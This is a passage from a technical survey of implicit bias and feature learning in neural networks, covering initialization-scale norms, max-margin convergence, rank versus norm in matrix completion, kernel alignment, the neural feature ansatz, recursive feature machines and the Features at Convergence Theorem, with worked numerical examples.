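| 0.01 | (0.016, 2.492) | 0.016 |

### A potential between two norms

Woodworth and colleagues proved that if gradient flow fits the data in this model, with any number of weights and examples, it reaches the fit that minimizes

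Q_α(w) = α² Σ q(wᵢ/α²), where q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z arcsinh(z/2)

The function q gives the penalty on a single weight, measured in units of α². Its slope is arcsinh(z/2), the inverse of the sinh in the exact solution, because the potential was derived by first solving the training dynamics and then finding a function whose minimum satisfies the same equations. The other two terms in q come from integrating the slope and setting q(0) = 0.

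For weights much smaller than α², q(z) is close to z²/4, so Q_α is proportional to the squared Euclidean norm. Doubling a weight quadruples its term in Q_α, so spreading the fit over several weights tends to lower Q_α. For weights much larger than α², q(z) grows roughly as |z| log |z|. As α approaches zero, the logarithm becomes nearly the same for every weight, and Q_α becomes proportional to the ℓ1 norm, |w₁| + |w₂| + …. Spreading the fit then no longer lowers Q_α, which is smallest when the fit uses the inputs that contribute most per unit of weight.

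In the example, Q₁ is 1.18 for (1, 2) and 1.42 for (0, 2.5). At α = 0.1, the order reverses, with values of 12.2 and 11.3.

The difference matters most when the true rule uses few inputs. If only r of d weights are nonzero and the inputs are Gaussian, the minimum-ℓ1 fit needs on the order of r log d examples to predict well, while the minimum-Euclidean-norm fit needs on the order of d. Small initialization helps here because the target is sparse, and it would not help if every input mattered a little.

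Reaching the ℓ1 limit can require an extremely small initialization scale α. In the example, the unwanted first weight shrinks in proportion to α. With a training input of (1, 1.1), it would shrink only as α^0.18, so making it ten times smaller would require an α about 300,000 times smaller. Woodworth and colleagues proved that some problems need α to be exponentially small. Training with such a small α is also slow, because the gradient approaches zero as the parameters do. Woodworth and colleagues suggest using the largest α that still generalizes well, and in their experiments the standard initialization, α = 1, was close to that value.

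Other details of the model also affect the result:

- **Depth.** If each weight is a difference of cubes or higher powers, the small-α limit is still the ℓ1 norm, but α no longer has to be exponentially small.
- **Relative sizes.** Starting some parameters larger than others changes the norm in the large-α limit but not in the small-α limit.
- **Width.** According to *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (2020), giving each weight k product terms has the same effect as multiplying the initial scale by √k. A wide model therefore needs smaller initial weights to stay in the rich regime.

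The bias of gradient flow depends on α because the flow keeps uᵢ² − vᵢ² at its initial value, 4α². Real training takes finite steps, and Aladrah, Ballarin and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse design of implicit bias by symmetry, stochasticity and holomorphic parametrizations*, showed that each SGD step multiplies this difference by 1 − η²g², where g is the gradient of the current batch's loss with respect to the weight. If the batches keep producing nonzero gradients and the steps are not too large, the difference shrinks toward zero and the bias shifts toward sparse weights. Aladrah and colleagues also worked backward from a desired bias to a parameterization. One that draws weights toward −1 and +1 did about as well as a tuned explicit penalty on a simulated physics problem.

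### Unequal layers

In the product model, 4α² measures both the overall scale of the initial weights and the imbalance between the two factors. Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024), in *Get rich quick*, varied scale and imbalance separately. For a ReLU neuron with incoming weights w and outgoing weight a, gradient flow preserves δ = a² − ‖w‖² if both layers have the same learning rate. When δ is large and positive, the incoming weights change faster, because their gradient is proportional to a. When δ is large and negative, the outgoing weight changes faster.

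In a linear network, features change quickly only if the layers start balanced. With a strong imbalance and enough neurons, training is lazy. ReLU networks behave differently because the direction of a neuron's incoming weights determines which inputs activate it. If the outgoing weights start large but the overall output starts small, these directions turn quickly while the output is still near zero, so the network learns new features even though its weights move very little. With the opposite imbalance, the directions stay almost fixed and the network fits the data by adjusting its outgoing weights.

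Kunin and colleagues tested this with a student network learning from a teacher on 100-dimensional inputs. The lowest test loss came from a small overall scale combined with large outgoing weights. Speeding up the first layer also reduced the number of examples needed on an artificial hierarchical task. In a one-layer transformer learning modular arithmetic, reducing the initial scale of the embedding weights, which made up less than 6 percent of the parameters, considerably shortened grokking, the delay between fitting the training data and performing well on new data. For nonlinear neurons, the theory covers only networks with one hidden layer, and it leaves out the finite steps and noise of SGD. Even so, the results show that the overall scale of the weights is not enough to predict whether a network will learn features.

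### Maximum margins in classification

A classifier that gets every training example right usually has no minimum-norm solution to settle on. With labels y = ±1, the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−y f(x))) keeps falling as the correct outputs grow, so the weights grow forever. Only their direction affects the predicted class. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that the weights of a linear classifier after t steps are

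w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

Here ŵ is the vector with the smallest Euclidean norm that satisfies yₙ ŵ·xₙ ≥ 1 for every training example. It gives the maximum-margin boundary, the one farthest from its nearest training example. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets and grows more slowly than log t for the rest.

An example's influence on the gradient falls exponentially with its output. An example with a correct output of 10 has about 22,000 times the influence of one with an output of 20. Eventually, only the examples nearest the boundary determine its direction.

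The theorem assumes that a linear boundary through the origin can separate the classes, that the loss has an exponential tail, and that the learning rate is fixed and small enough. It holds for any initial weights. The limit is specific to gradient descent, and optimizers such as Adam can have a different one.

The direction of the weights converges very slowly to the maximum-margin direction. The loss falls as 1/t, but the gap between the two directions shrinks only as 1/log t. Going from a thousand steps to a million cuts the loss about a thousandfold but only halves the gap. Soudry and colleagues suggest that this is why further training can improve test accuracy even when the training loss is already tiny.

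Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended the result to networks whose output scales by c^L when all the weights scale by c. ReLU networks with L layers and no constant terms have this property. The normalized margin is the smallest output in favor of the correct label on any training example, divided by ‖θ‖^L, so rescaling the weights cannot raise it. Once the loss is low enough to guarantee that the network classifies every training example correctly, a smoothed version of this margin never decreases. Any direction the weights settle into satisfies the KKT conditions, which are first-order conditions for a maximum margin. This is weaker than the linear result, because a point that satisfies them need not be even a local maximum. For ReLU networks, the proof also requires gradient flow rather than finite steps.

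Lyu and Li's experiments confirmed that the process is slow. After 10,000 passes through MNIST at a constant learning rate, a convolutional network's normalized margin was only about 0.00018. Raising the learning rate as the loss fell brought the margin to about 0.0012, with a training loss below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰, far lower than ordinary training reaches.

This slowness explains how initial scale can still matter in classification. *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* shows that training a simple linear network for long enough produces the rich bias from any initial scale, but a larger initial scale requires reaching a much lower loss. In Woodworth and colleagues' MNIST experiment, networks with large initial weights still did worse even after the loss fell below 10⁻⁵.

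### Norms that grow while rank falls

The main objection to norm-based explanations comes from matrix completion, the task of filling in a matrix's missing entries. The model is a linear network, a product of two or more trained matrices, and the known entries are its training data. When the initial weights are small, gradient descent often finds a low-rank solution, a matrix built from a few patterns of rows and columns. Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured that gradient descent minimizes the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values, which are the strengths of those patterns.

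The experiments of Woodworth and colleagues fit this conjecture. They observed 60 entries of a rank-one 10 × 10 matrix, and small initial weights led to a solution with nearly the smallest possible nuclear norm. But the true matrix had both low rank and a low nuclear norm, so the experiment could not show whether gradient descent was favoring low rank or low nuclear norm.

Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, found a problem in which the two conflict. Three entries of a 2 × 2 matrix are known, and the top-left entry, z, is missing:

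| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | z | 1 |
| Row 2 | 1 | 0 |

The nuclear and Euclidean norms are both smallest at z = 0, and keeping any other norm near its minimum also requires z to stay within a bounded range. The rank is 2 for every z, but the matrix gets closer to rank 1 as z grows. Both singular values are 1 at z = 0, and they are about 10.1 and 0.1 at z = 10. Razin and Cohen track this with the effective rank, a continuous measure based on how evenly the singular values are spread. It falls from 2 at z = 0 to about 1.06 at z = 10.

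The determinant shows which one training favors. For a 2 × 2 matrix, it is the product of the top-left entry, z, and the bottom-right entry, minus the product of the other two. Every matrix that fits the data has determinant −1. Razin and Cohen proved that under gradient flow, with layers that start balanced, the determinant never changes sign. If it starts positive, then as the two entries with target 1 approach 1, the product of z and the bottom-right entry must stay above about 1. The bottom-right entry is approaching 0, so z must grow in size without limit. When the bottom-right entry is within 0.01 of 0, the size of z is already about 100 or more.

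Every norm of the matrix therefore goes to infinity as the loss goes to zero, while the effective rank falls toward its minimum of 1. With standard random initial weights, the determinant starts positive half the time, and making the weights smaller doesn't change that probability. The growth matters because z is itself the model's prediction. It could be ignored in classification, where only the direction of the weights matters.

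A similar result holds if the known 0 is replaced by a small number ε. The norms then stay finite, but they can still end up far above their minimum when ε is small enough. The theorem does not guarantee that the loss reaches zero. Razin and Cohen proved that it does for one type of two-layer initialization and otherwise relied on experiments. In those experiments, the missing entry grew as predicted at first and then more slowly, especially with only two layers.

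One proposal is that gradient descent favors low rank instead of a small norm. *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* (2024) develops this proposal. In experiments, a related model for arrays with more than two dimensions, which corresponds to a type of nonlinear network, also tended toward low rank. This rules out norm minimization as a general law for these models, though norms may still predict the outcome on many ordinary problems. It also doesn't settle how to define rank for a typical ReLU network.

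### Distance along the training path

Perhaps the norm that gradient descent keeps small measures the change in the network's parameters instead of the function it computes. In lazy training, adding a penalty λ‖θ − θ₀‖² on distance from the starting point θ₀ and letting λ shrink to zero selects the same fit as gradient flow. Whittle, Vaidhyanathan and colleagues (2026) proved in *Canonical Regularisation of Wide Feature-Learning Neural Networks* that the two fits differ in the rich regime.

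Gradient flow can end at a different solution from the one closest to its starting point, even in the model f(x) = uvx with one training example, x = 1 and y = 1. Any u and v whose product is 1 fit this example. Starting from (u, v) = (2, 0), gradient flow preserves u² − v² = 4 and ends at about (2.06, 0.49), while the closest fit is about (2.11, 0.47). Both solutions compute the same function here, but in larger models the solution that gradient flow reaches and the closest one can make different predictions on new inputs. Woodworth and colleagues found that their potential Q_α also differs from distance in parameter space.

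The cause is the curved path that the parameters take in the rich regime. In lazy training, the gradients of the network's output with respect to its parameters are constant, so the parameters move only within a flat space. When the path curves, a penalty on straight-line distance from the initialization pulls partly along the set of parameters that fit the data, where the training loss is constant. However weak the penalty is, it eventually moves the parameters along this set to a different solution.

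Whittle and colleagues replace straight-line distance with geodesic ridge. They measure the shortest route from the starting point along the curved surface of nearby parameter settings from which gradient flow reaches the same solution. They also penalize leaving that surface in directions that don't change the training outputs. A vanishing penalty of this form selects the solution that gradient flow finds. But the definition depends on where gradient flow ends up, so it is harder to use for prediction than Q_α, which can be written down before training.

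Geodesic ridge takes too much computation for large networks, so Whittle and colleagues instead use arc ridge, the squared length of the path that training has taken. They tested it on two pretrained networks, one that estimates age from photographs of faces and one that predicts review scores from text. Strong penalties on straight-line distance or on the size of the weights sharply increased the test error, while strong arc ridge increased it only slightly. With weak penalties and early stopping, all the methods performed about equally. These experiments support arc ridge as a regularizer for fine-tuning, but they don't directly test which fit unpenalized training selects.

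The theorem assumes smooth nonlinearities, squared loss and gradient flow. It also assumes that the matrix of output gradients on the training examples stays well-conditioned near every fit, so that training can always adjust each output without extreme sensitivity. Whittle and colleagues checked this condition along some training paths but list rigorously verifying it for specific networks as an open problem.

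### Finitely many directions in very wide networks

Another approach is to describe the trained network directly, without looking for a norm. In *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks* (July 2026), Liang, Jacobs and Montúfar proved that an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer can end up with neurons pointing in only finitely many directions, where a neuron's direction includes its constant term as well as its incoming weights. Neurons with the same direction respond to the same inputs, so a single neuron can replace them all. Liang and colleagues call this effective width collapse.

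The number of directions is at most 2P − 1, where P is the number of ways a flat boundary can divide the training inputs into two groups, including the case where one group is empty. For 10 points in general position in a plane, P is 46 and the limit is 91 directions. The limit grows rapidly with dimension. For 50 points in general position in 49 or more dimensions, it is about 10¹⁵, far more than the width of any real network. The theorem therefore shows that the number is finite but gives no useful estimate for image data. In an experiment with 1,000 neurons and two-dimensional inputs, the neurons gathered along a few directions.

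Each remaining direction must activate on at least one training input, and no two can produce the same pattern of positive, negative and zero sums across the training inputs. The network's function consists of flat pieces joined along finitely many boundaries.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- Training uses squared loss and SGD with added Gaussian noise and weight decay. The weight decay can have any positive strength but cannot be zero, so this is not implicit bias in the strict sense.
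- The network's output is an average over its neurons. The width goes to infinity and the step size to zero, then the training time goes to infinity, and only afterward does the added noise go to zero.
- The proof starts with a smoothed ReLU and limits on the size of its output and weights, then removes the smoothing and the limits.
- The distribution of neurons converges as the noise and the limits disappear, in a sense strong enough to control the average squared size of the weights. Liang and colleagues assume this and have not proved it in general.

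In return, the theorem requires only that the training inputs be distinct. Most earlier proofs of this kind of collapse needed special data, such as inputs at right angles to one another, and many also needed very small initial weights. This theorem holds at any initial scale because the noise and unlimited training time remove the influence of the starting weights.

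## Feature alignment: how learned features turn toward the labels

Features in networks of ordinary size also concentrate along a few directions during training, and these directions tend to predict the labels. Researchers call this feature alignment. Some see it as a form of implicit bias, because concentrating the features this way leaves the network less capacity to fit noise, however many weights it has.

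### How the tangent kernel changes during training

Baratin, George and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Regularization via Neural Feature Alignment*, studied alignment through tangent features, the gradients of a network's output with respect to its weights. The inner products of these features make up the NTK. The features and the NTK both change in the rich regime, so Baratin and colleagues recomputed the NTK throughout training.

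The NTK's eigenvalues still determine how fast the network learns each pattern, but only for the current step. A pattern with eigenvalue λⱼ has learning rate ηλⱼ, so if λⱼ grows tenfold during training, the same error along that pattern produces a correction ten times as large.

Baratin and colleagues used two measures to follow these changes. The first is the effective rank, exp(−Σ μⱼ ln μⱼ), where μⱼ is eigenvalue j's share of the total. It equals the number of eigenvalues when they are all the same size and approaches 1 when one of them dominates. The second is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the kernel matrix K with the matrix K_Y = YYᵀ built from the list of labels Y:

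CKA = Tr(K K_Y) / (‖K‖ ‖K_Y‖)

Both matrices are first centered by subtracting the average features and labels. ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of K's squared entries. CKA ranges from 0 to 1.

Suppose a centered kernel has three equal eigenvalues and the labels match one of its eigenvectors. The effective rank is 3 and the CKA is 0.58. If the eigenvalue of the matching eigenvector grows tenfold, the effective rank falls to 1.76 and the CKA rises to 0.99. If one of the other eigenvalues grows tenfold instead, the effective rank also falls to 1.76, but the CKA drops to 0.10. A low effective rank therefore shows only that the kernel has concentrated on a few eigenvectors, while a high CKA also requires those eigenvectors to match the labels.

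In the main experiment, Baratin and colleagues trained VGG19, a 19-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. They computed the kernel on batches of 100 images, which gives 1,000 eigenvalues because the network has ten outputs per image. By the time the network fitted all its training images, the largest and the average eigenvalue had both grown more than a hundredfold. Larger eigenvalues grew faster than smaller ones. The effective rank fell early in training to less than 10 percent of its starting value, and the top 40 eigenvalues came to make up more than 70 percent of the sum of all eigenvalues. The kernel's CKA with the labels rose during training.

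The patterns are visible in a two-dimensional task where the label depends on whether a point lies inside a circle. After 2,000 steps, some of the leading patterns traced the circle, and the 20th eigenvalue had fallen from 1.5 percent to 0.2 percent of the first.

Randomizing half of the CIFAR-10 labels weakened the effect, with the effective rank falling to just under 20 percent of its starting value instead of under 10 percent. With heavy label noise, the rank fell while test accuracy was improving and rose again once the network began to overfit. While accuracy was improving, CKA was much higher on the test images, which had correct labels, than on the partly mislabeled training images, so the kernel was aligning more with the real classes than with the noise.

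Another experiment mixed 10,000 ordinary MNIST digits with 1,000 difficult examples, which were either digits with random labels or handwritten Japanese characters. CKA rose faster and higher on the ordinary digits. It also rose on the Japanese characters, which contain real patterns, but later in training. Because larger eigenvalues mean faster learning, Baratin and colleagues interpret this as a tendency to learn easy patterns first. Greater depth and a higher learning rate both strengthened alignment. When they cut the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.003, the effective rank still fell, but only to about three times the level reached at 0.01.

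### How alignment could limit capacity

To connect alignment with generalization, Baratin and colleagues turned to linear models and a quantity called Rademacher complexity. It measures how closely the functions in a class can match random labels on the training inputs, and a lower value gives a better guarantee on new data. Suppose step t of training moves the weights by at most mₜ, and Φₜ is the table of features at that step, with one row for each of the n examples. The complexity of the functions that training can reach is then at most

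(1/n) Σ mₜ‖Φₜ‖

This suggests rescaling the features after each step to keep the terms small, and Baratin and colleagues designed an algorithm, SuperNat, to do this. In the case they solved exactly, SuperNat multiplies the strength of each feature direction by the size of the remaining error along it, so directions with large errors grow stronger relative to the others. They tested it on 50 examples with one informative feature and ten noise features. SuperNat had a lower test error than ordinary gradient descent because learning along the noise directions slowed and eventually stopped.

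SuperNat produces alignment by design, and Baratin and colleagues' suggestion that ordinary training has the same benefit in neural networks is only a working hypothesis. The bound also assumes a sequence of features fixed in advance, but a network's features depend on its data. Baratin and colleagues nevertheless computed a similar sum for networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The sum tracked the gap between training and test performance as they varied the width and the share of wrong labels. Only one of the other complexity measures they compared did the same.

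### Silent alignment

Alignment can finish before the loss has noticeably fallen. Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, called this silent alignment and worked out its timing in a linear network with one hidden layer, f(x) = a·Wx. The target is y = sβ·x, where β is a unit vector and s is the signal strength. The initial weights have a small scale σ, and the data are whitened, so the inputs vary equally in every direction.

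While the weights are tiny, the output is close to zero and the error is close to −y. Gradient flow then gives

da/dt = sWβ and dW/dt = s aβᵀ

The second equation adds to W only along β. Growth in this part of W speeds up growth in a, and vice versa, so both increase roughly as e^(st). After a time of order 1/s, W points mostly along β, whatever its initial direction. The loss has barely changed by then because the weights are still small. It starts to fall after a time of order (1/s) log(s/σ²). With s = 1, reducing σ from 0.1 to 0.001 triples the time before the loss starts to fall but doesn't change the time W takes to align with β.

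From then on, the NTK keeps the form x·x′ + (β·x)(β·x′) and only its overall scale grows. The trained network therefore computes the same function as kernel regression with its final NTK. A network can learn features and still be equivalent to a kernel method whose kernel depends on the labels.

Atanasov and colleagues found the same sequence in a ReLU network trained on 1,000 whitened images of the digits 0 and 1. The kernel finished aligning at about time 50, and the loss began to change at about time 300. Kernel regression with the final NTK closely reproduced the network's predictions on test images, while regression with the initial NTK did not. A Wide-ResNet trained with Adam on 100 whitened CIFAR-10 images behaved similarly. In linear networks with more than two layers, as σ shrinks, the alignment time and the time at which the loss begins to change grow at the same rate, so small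 weights separate them less clearly. Alignment still came first in the experiments.

The effect is weaker on ordinary images, which vary much more in some directions than in others. In a linear network, W first turns toward Σβ, where Σ is the correlation matrix of the inputs, so high-variance directions pull it away from β. W then has to turn back toward β while the loss is falling. In ReLU networks trained on CIFAR-10 images without full whitening, alignment also kept changing as the loss fell. These networks' predictions differed from those of the final NTK, although this kernel still did far better than the initial one.

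### Aligned kernels that make the same predictions

Alignment does not always change a kernel's predictions. Suppose the linear network above learns from the earlier example, x = (1, 2) with y = 5, so that β = (1, 2)/√5. The unaligned kernel x·x′ is 5 between the example and itself, and 1 between the example and the new input (1, 0). It therefore predicts 1 for the new input. Alignment adds (β·x)(β·x′), which is 5 for the first pair and 1 for the second. Both kernel values double, to 10 and 2, so the prediction is still 1.

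Atanasov and colleagues show that in the linear network, kernel regression with the NTK from any point in training gives the final solution, which is the fit with the smallest Euclidean norm. In the digit experiment, however, the initial and final kernels made different predictions.

LeJeune and Alemohammad (2023), in *An Adaptive Tangent Feature Perspective of Neural Networks*, proved a related result for a simplified model. Their model keeps the tangent features from the start of training but lets a matrix M transform them, and it chooses M and the coefficients together, with a penalty on large changes to either. If the penalty treats all directions alike and M can be any matrix, the adapted kernel is

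K(x, x′) = K₀(x, x′) + c Δ(x)Δ(x′)

where K₀ is the initial kernel, Δ(x) is the total change in the output on x, and c is the same for all inputs. The kernel has aligned with what the model learned, yet the predictions are exactly those of regression with K₀. The added term is stronger relative to K₀ when the initial features need large coefficients to fit the labels, so in this model strong alignment indicates a task that was hard for those features.

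Restricting the form of M changes the predictions. If M can only rescale each feature separately, one natural penalty leads to the fit with the smallest ℓ1 norm, the same bias that small initial weights produce in the product model. LeJeune and Alemohammad say their model is far from an exact account of real networks, but it shows that an increase in CKA alone does not prove that training has selected a different function.

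Alignment may speed up training even where it doesn't change the predictions. In *A Theory of Neural Tangent Kernel Alignment and Its Influence on Training*, Shan and Bordelon (2021) studied a toy model in which the kernel changes to accelerate training, and found that this requirement alone produced alignment with the target. They also found that in nonlinear networks with several outputs, each output's kernel aligns most strongly with its own target.

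### The neural feature ansatz

Tangent features have one entry for every weight, so they are hard to interpret. The average gradient outer product (AGOP) instead uses gradients with respect to the input, and shows which input directions change the output most. For n training inputs, it is

AGOP = (1/n) Σ ∇f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ

For f(x) = 3x₁ with two inputs, the gradient is (3, 0) everywhere. Its outer product with itself, and therefore the AGOP, is the matrix

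| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 9 | 0 |
| x₂ | 0 | 0 |

The eigenvalue for the x₁ direction is 9, the squared slope of f, and the eigenvalue for x₂ is 0 because f does not depend on x₂.

In *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022) proposed the neural feature ansatz, under which each layer's weight matrix W satisfies WᵀW ∝ AGOP, with the AGOP taken with respect to that layer's input. Later versions allow a power of the AGOP. WᵀW shows how strongly the layer responds to each input direction, so under the ansatz a layer amplifies the directions on which the output depends. For example, a linear network with one hidden neuron can compute 3x₁ with incoming weights (√3, 0) and outgoing weight √3. The top-left entry is 3 in WᵀW and 9 in the AGOP, and all other entries are zero, so the two matrices are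 proportional.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained networks with five hidden layers on 121 tabular classification tasks. They set the first layer's initial weights near zero and subtracted every layer's initial weights before comparing WᵀW with the AGOP. The median correlation was above 0.85. For the first layer of networks trained on four face-recognition tasks, such as detecting a smile or a necktie, the correlation was at least 0.97.

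The AGOP can also reveal when a network relies on an unexpected feature. A network trained to detect lipstick in photographs was 90.8 percent accurate, but its AGOP highlighted the eyes. Radhakrishnan and colleagues found that accuracy fell by only 3.7 percentage points when they replaced the lips in every test image with those of one person, but by 27.2 points, to slightly above chance, when they replaced the eyes.

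The ansatz began as an empirical observation, with proofs only for special cases. The simplest case has one training example x and first-layer weights W that start at zero. Every gradient step adds a matrix whose rows are multiples of x, so W always has the form vxᵀ for some vector v, and WᵀW is proportional to xxᵀ. The network depends on its input only through W, so its gradient with respect to the input is also a multiple of x, and the AGOP is proportional to xxᵀ. With several examples, each contributes its own direction, and exact proportionality no longer follows from this argument. The other proofs cover cases such as a single gradient step or later layers with fixed random weights.

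Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala (2024), in *Feature learning as alignment*, explained why gradient descent tends to produce the correlation in general. By the chain rule, the AGOP for a layer equals WᵀKW, where K is now the AGOP with respect to the layer's weighted sums. If K were the identity, WᵀKW would equal WᵀW and the ansatz would hold. K is usually far from the identity, but gradient descent changes W most in the directions to which the output is sensitive, which are K's leading directions. In one task, the correlation fell from 0.93 to 0.53 when Beaglehole and colleagues gave K random eigenvectors but kept its eigenvalues.

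They also measured the correlation between the two matrices using only the changes in the weights since initialization. This correlation was close to 1 early in training, even when large initial weights hid it in the full matrices. The correlation between the full matrices usually rose to a similar level as the changes outgrew the initial weights. A modified optimizer that normalizes the gradients layer by layer greatly increased the correlation and improved the learned features.

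### Recursive feature machines

Any differentiable predictor has an AGOP, so other models can use it to learn features too. Radhakrishnan and colleagues built the recursive feature machine (RFM), which adds feature learning to an ordinary kernel method:

1. Start with a feature matrix M equal to the identity, so that all input directions count equally.
2. Fit the training data using the kernel K_M(x, z) = exp(−γ‖x − z‖_M), where ‖x − z‖²_M = (x − z)ᵀM(x − z). The fit is f(x) = Σ αᵢK_M(xᵢ, x), with the coefficients α chosen to reproduce the training labels.
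3. Compute the AGOP of f on the training inputs and use it as the new M.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, usually for a few rounds.

If the AGOP after the first round is the matrix for 3x₁ above, two inputs that differ by 1 in x₁ are now a distance of 3 apart. Two inputs that differ only in x₂ are at distance zero, so the next fit treats them as identical. Many versions first raise the AGOP to a power, usually 1/2 according to *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels* (2026).

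On the 121 tabular tasks, the RFM averaged 85.4 percent accuracy, compared with 83.8 percent for the same kernel without feature learning and 79.4 percent for neural networks. Training on all the tasks took 40 minutes for the RFM and 5 hours for the networks. On 12 face-recognition tasks, the RFM's leading feature had a correlation above 0.99 with that of a trained network's first layer. An RFM does not use gradient descent on network weights, so the AGOP alone can supply useful features. However, the RFM learns only features of the raw input, which correspond to a network's first layer.

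Even though the first fit uses no learned features, its AGOP can reliably identify the input directions that matter. *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace* (2026) proves this for targets that depend on only a few directions. Under the theorem's conditions, the first fit captures mainly the low-degree part of the target, but its AGOP already identifies all the relevant directions. One update then amplifies them and leaves the others almost unchanged.

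*Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (2026) describes a setting with Gaussian inputs where this fails. The share of the AGOP that lies along the relevant directions goes to zero as the problem grows, even if the average is over unlimited fresh inputs, so the RFM has almost no signal to amplify. The proof also covers an average over a large independent sample, but not an average over the training inputs, which the standard algorithm uses.

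For linear models, the RFM is closely related to iteratively reweighted least squares, a classical method that solves a series of least-squares problems and uses each solution to set the penalties for the next, with smaller penalties on directions that the last solution used heavily. With one output and an exact fit w, the AGOP is wwᵀ, so the next round returns w again. Cheng, Kiani and colleagues (2026) analyzed the case of several outputs and noisy labels in *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines*. They showed that with n examples in d dimensions, the learned feature matrix stays within an error of order √(d/n) of its infinite-data counterpart at every round, so four times as much data halves the error bound.

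### The Features at Convergence Theorem

The ansatz has no general derivation, so it is hard to know in advance when it will fail. Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, derived an alternative from the fact that the gradient of the training objective is zero when training converges. The theorem, which they abbreviate as FACT, requires weight decay, so the objective is

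(1/n) Σ ℓᵢ + (λ/2)‖θ‖²

where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i and λ > 0 is the strength of the weight decay. Suppose a layer multiplies its input hᵢ by W, and let gᵢ be the gradient of ℓᵢ with respect to the result, Whᵢ. By the chain rule, the gradient of ℓᵢ with respect to W is gᵢhᵢᵀ. Setting the gradient of the whole objective to zero gives

λW + (1/n) Σ gᵢhᵢᵀ = 0

Multiplying on the left by Wᵀ turns gᵢ into Wᵀgᵢ, which is the gradient of ℓᵢ with respect to the layer's input. Rearranging gives the theorem:

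WᵀW = −(1/(nλ)) Σ (∇ₕℓᵢ) hᵢᵀ

The left side is the matrix in the neural feature ansatz. The right side weights each example's features by their effect on the loss instead of the output.

The network f(x) = awx, which has two weights, illustrates the result. With one training example (x = 1, y = 1), squared loss ½(f − y)², and weight decay λ = 0.1, one solution is a = w = √0.9. Weight decay prevents an exact fit, so the output is 0.9 and the error is −0.1. This small error determines the features. The gradient of the loss with respect to x is the error times aw, or −0.09, and dividing it by −λ gives 0.9, which equals w².

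In networks with five hidden layers trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the two sides of the theorem generally agreed more closely at convergence than the two sides of the ansatz. Boix-Adsera and colleagues then put the new formula into the RFM in place of the AGOP. On 120 of the tabular datasets, the two versions performed almost equally:

| Method | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|
| RFM using the theorem | 85.22% |
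| RFM using the theorem, averaged with the previous round | 84.99% |
| RFM using the AGOP | 85.10% |
| Fixed kernel | 83.71% |

The two versions also learned very similar features for sparse parity, a task in which the label depends on the sign of the product of a few inputs. Two, three or four of the 50 inputs mattered, and both feature matrices identified them. With four relevant inputs and 25,000 examples, the version using the theorem improved suddenly, a pattern also seen in neural networks.

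Both versions trained on half of all the sums in addition modulo 61, a task that neural networks can solve with periodic features. Both reached 100 percent accuracy on the other half after a delay resembling grokking. Their feature matrices had the same repeating structure but different entries.

Boix-Adsera and colleagues explain this similarity for kernels that depend on inner products. For these kernels, the AGOP and a symmetrized version of the theorem's matrix are both weighted sums over pairs of training examples. They differ only in the weights, which are larger for more similar pairs in both sums. In the modular-addition experiment, the two sets of weights were nearly proportional.

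### A case in which the ansatz fails

The same paper constructs a task on which the theorem holds and the ansatz fails almost completely. The target has four inputs:

y = 0.02x₁x₂ + x₃x₄

Nearly every training input is (1, 1, 0, 0). With probability 1 in 100,000, an input is drawn at random, with each entry equal to 0, 1 or 2. At the common input, the gradient of the target is (0.02, 0.02, 0, 0). The last two entries are zero because x₃ and x₄ are both zero there, so changing only one leaves their product at zero. The AGOP averages over the inputs, so it mostly reflects the x₁ and x₂ directions.

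The weights show the opposite pattern. The network must learn both products to fit the rare inputs, and x₃x₄ has a coefficient 50 times as large as x₁x₂. To compute the function using the least total weight, the network has to put most of its first-layer weight on x₃ and x₄. In a trained network with ten hidden neurons, the cosine similarity between WᵀW and the AGOP was below 0.068, while for the theorem's matrix it was 0.994. Real datasets are rarely this lopsided, but the example shows that a direction can be important to the function and still have little effect on the output for typical inputs.

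The theorem's matrix has a low correlation with the weights for most of training, and the correlation rises sharply only near convergence. This makes the theorem less useful for following features as they develop.

### Deeper networks and other optimizers

Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, showed that the right power of the AGOP depends on depth. They studied linear networks whose layers start balanced, which means that WₗWₗᵀ = Wₗ₊₁ᵀWₗ₊₁ for each pair of adjacent layers. With L layers under gradient flow, the first layer satisfies

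W₁ᵀW₁ = AGOP^(1/L)

throughout training. For a network with the two outputs 4x₁ and x₂, for example, the AGOP has eigenvalues 16 and 1. The corresponding eigenvalues of W₁ᵀW₁ are 4 and 1 with two layers, but 2 and 1 with four. If the layers start unbalanced, weight decay makes the imbalance shrink exponentially, and the relation holds in the limit.

Tansley and colleagues tested this on networks with two to five linear layers followed by one ReLU layer. They trained the networks with Adam and with gradient descent and SGD, each with and without momentum. When the target depended on two directions and the labels had no noise, a weight decay of 0.01 brought the cosine similarity to at least 0.99 for every optimizer and depth. With a weight decay of 0.00001 and five layers, it ranged from 0.91 to 0.96. Deeper networks took longer to align. When the target depended on all 20 input directions,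 SGD with momentum reached only 0.93 at five layers, even with the stronger weight decay.

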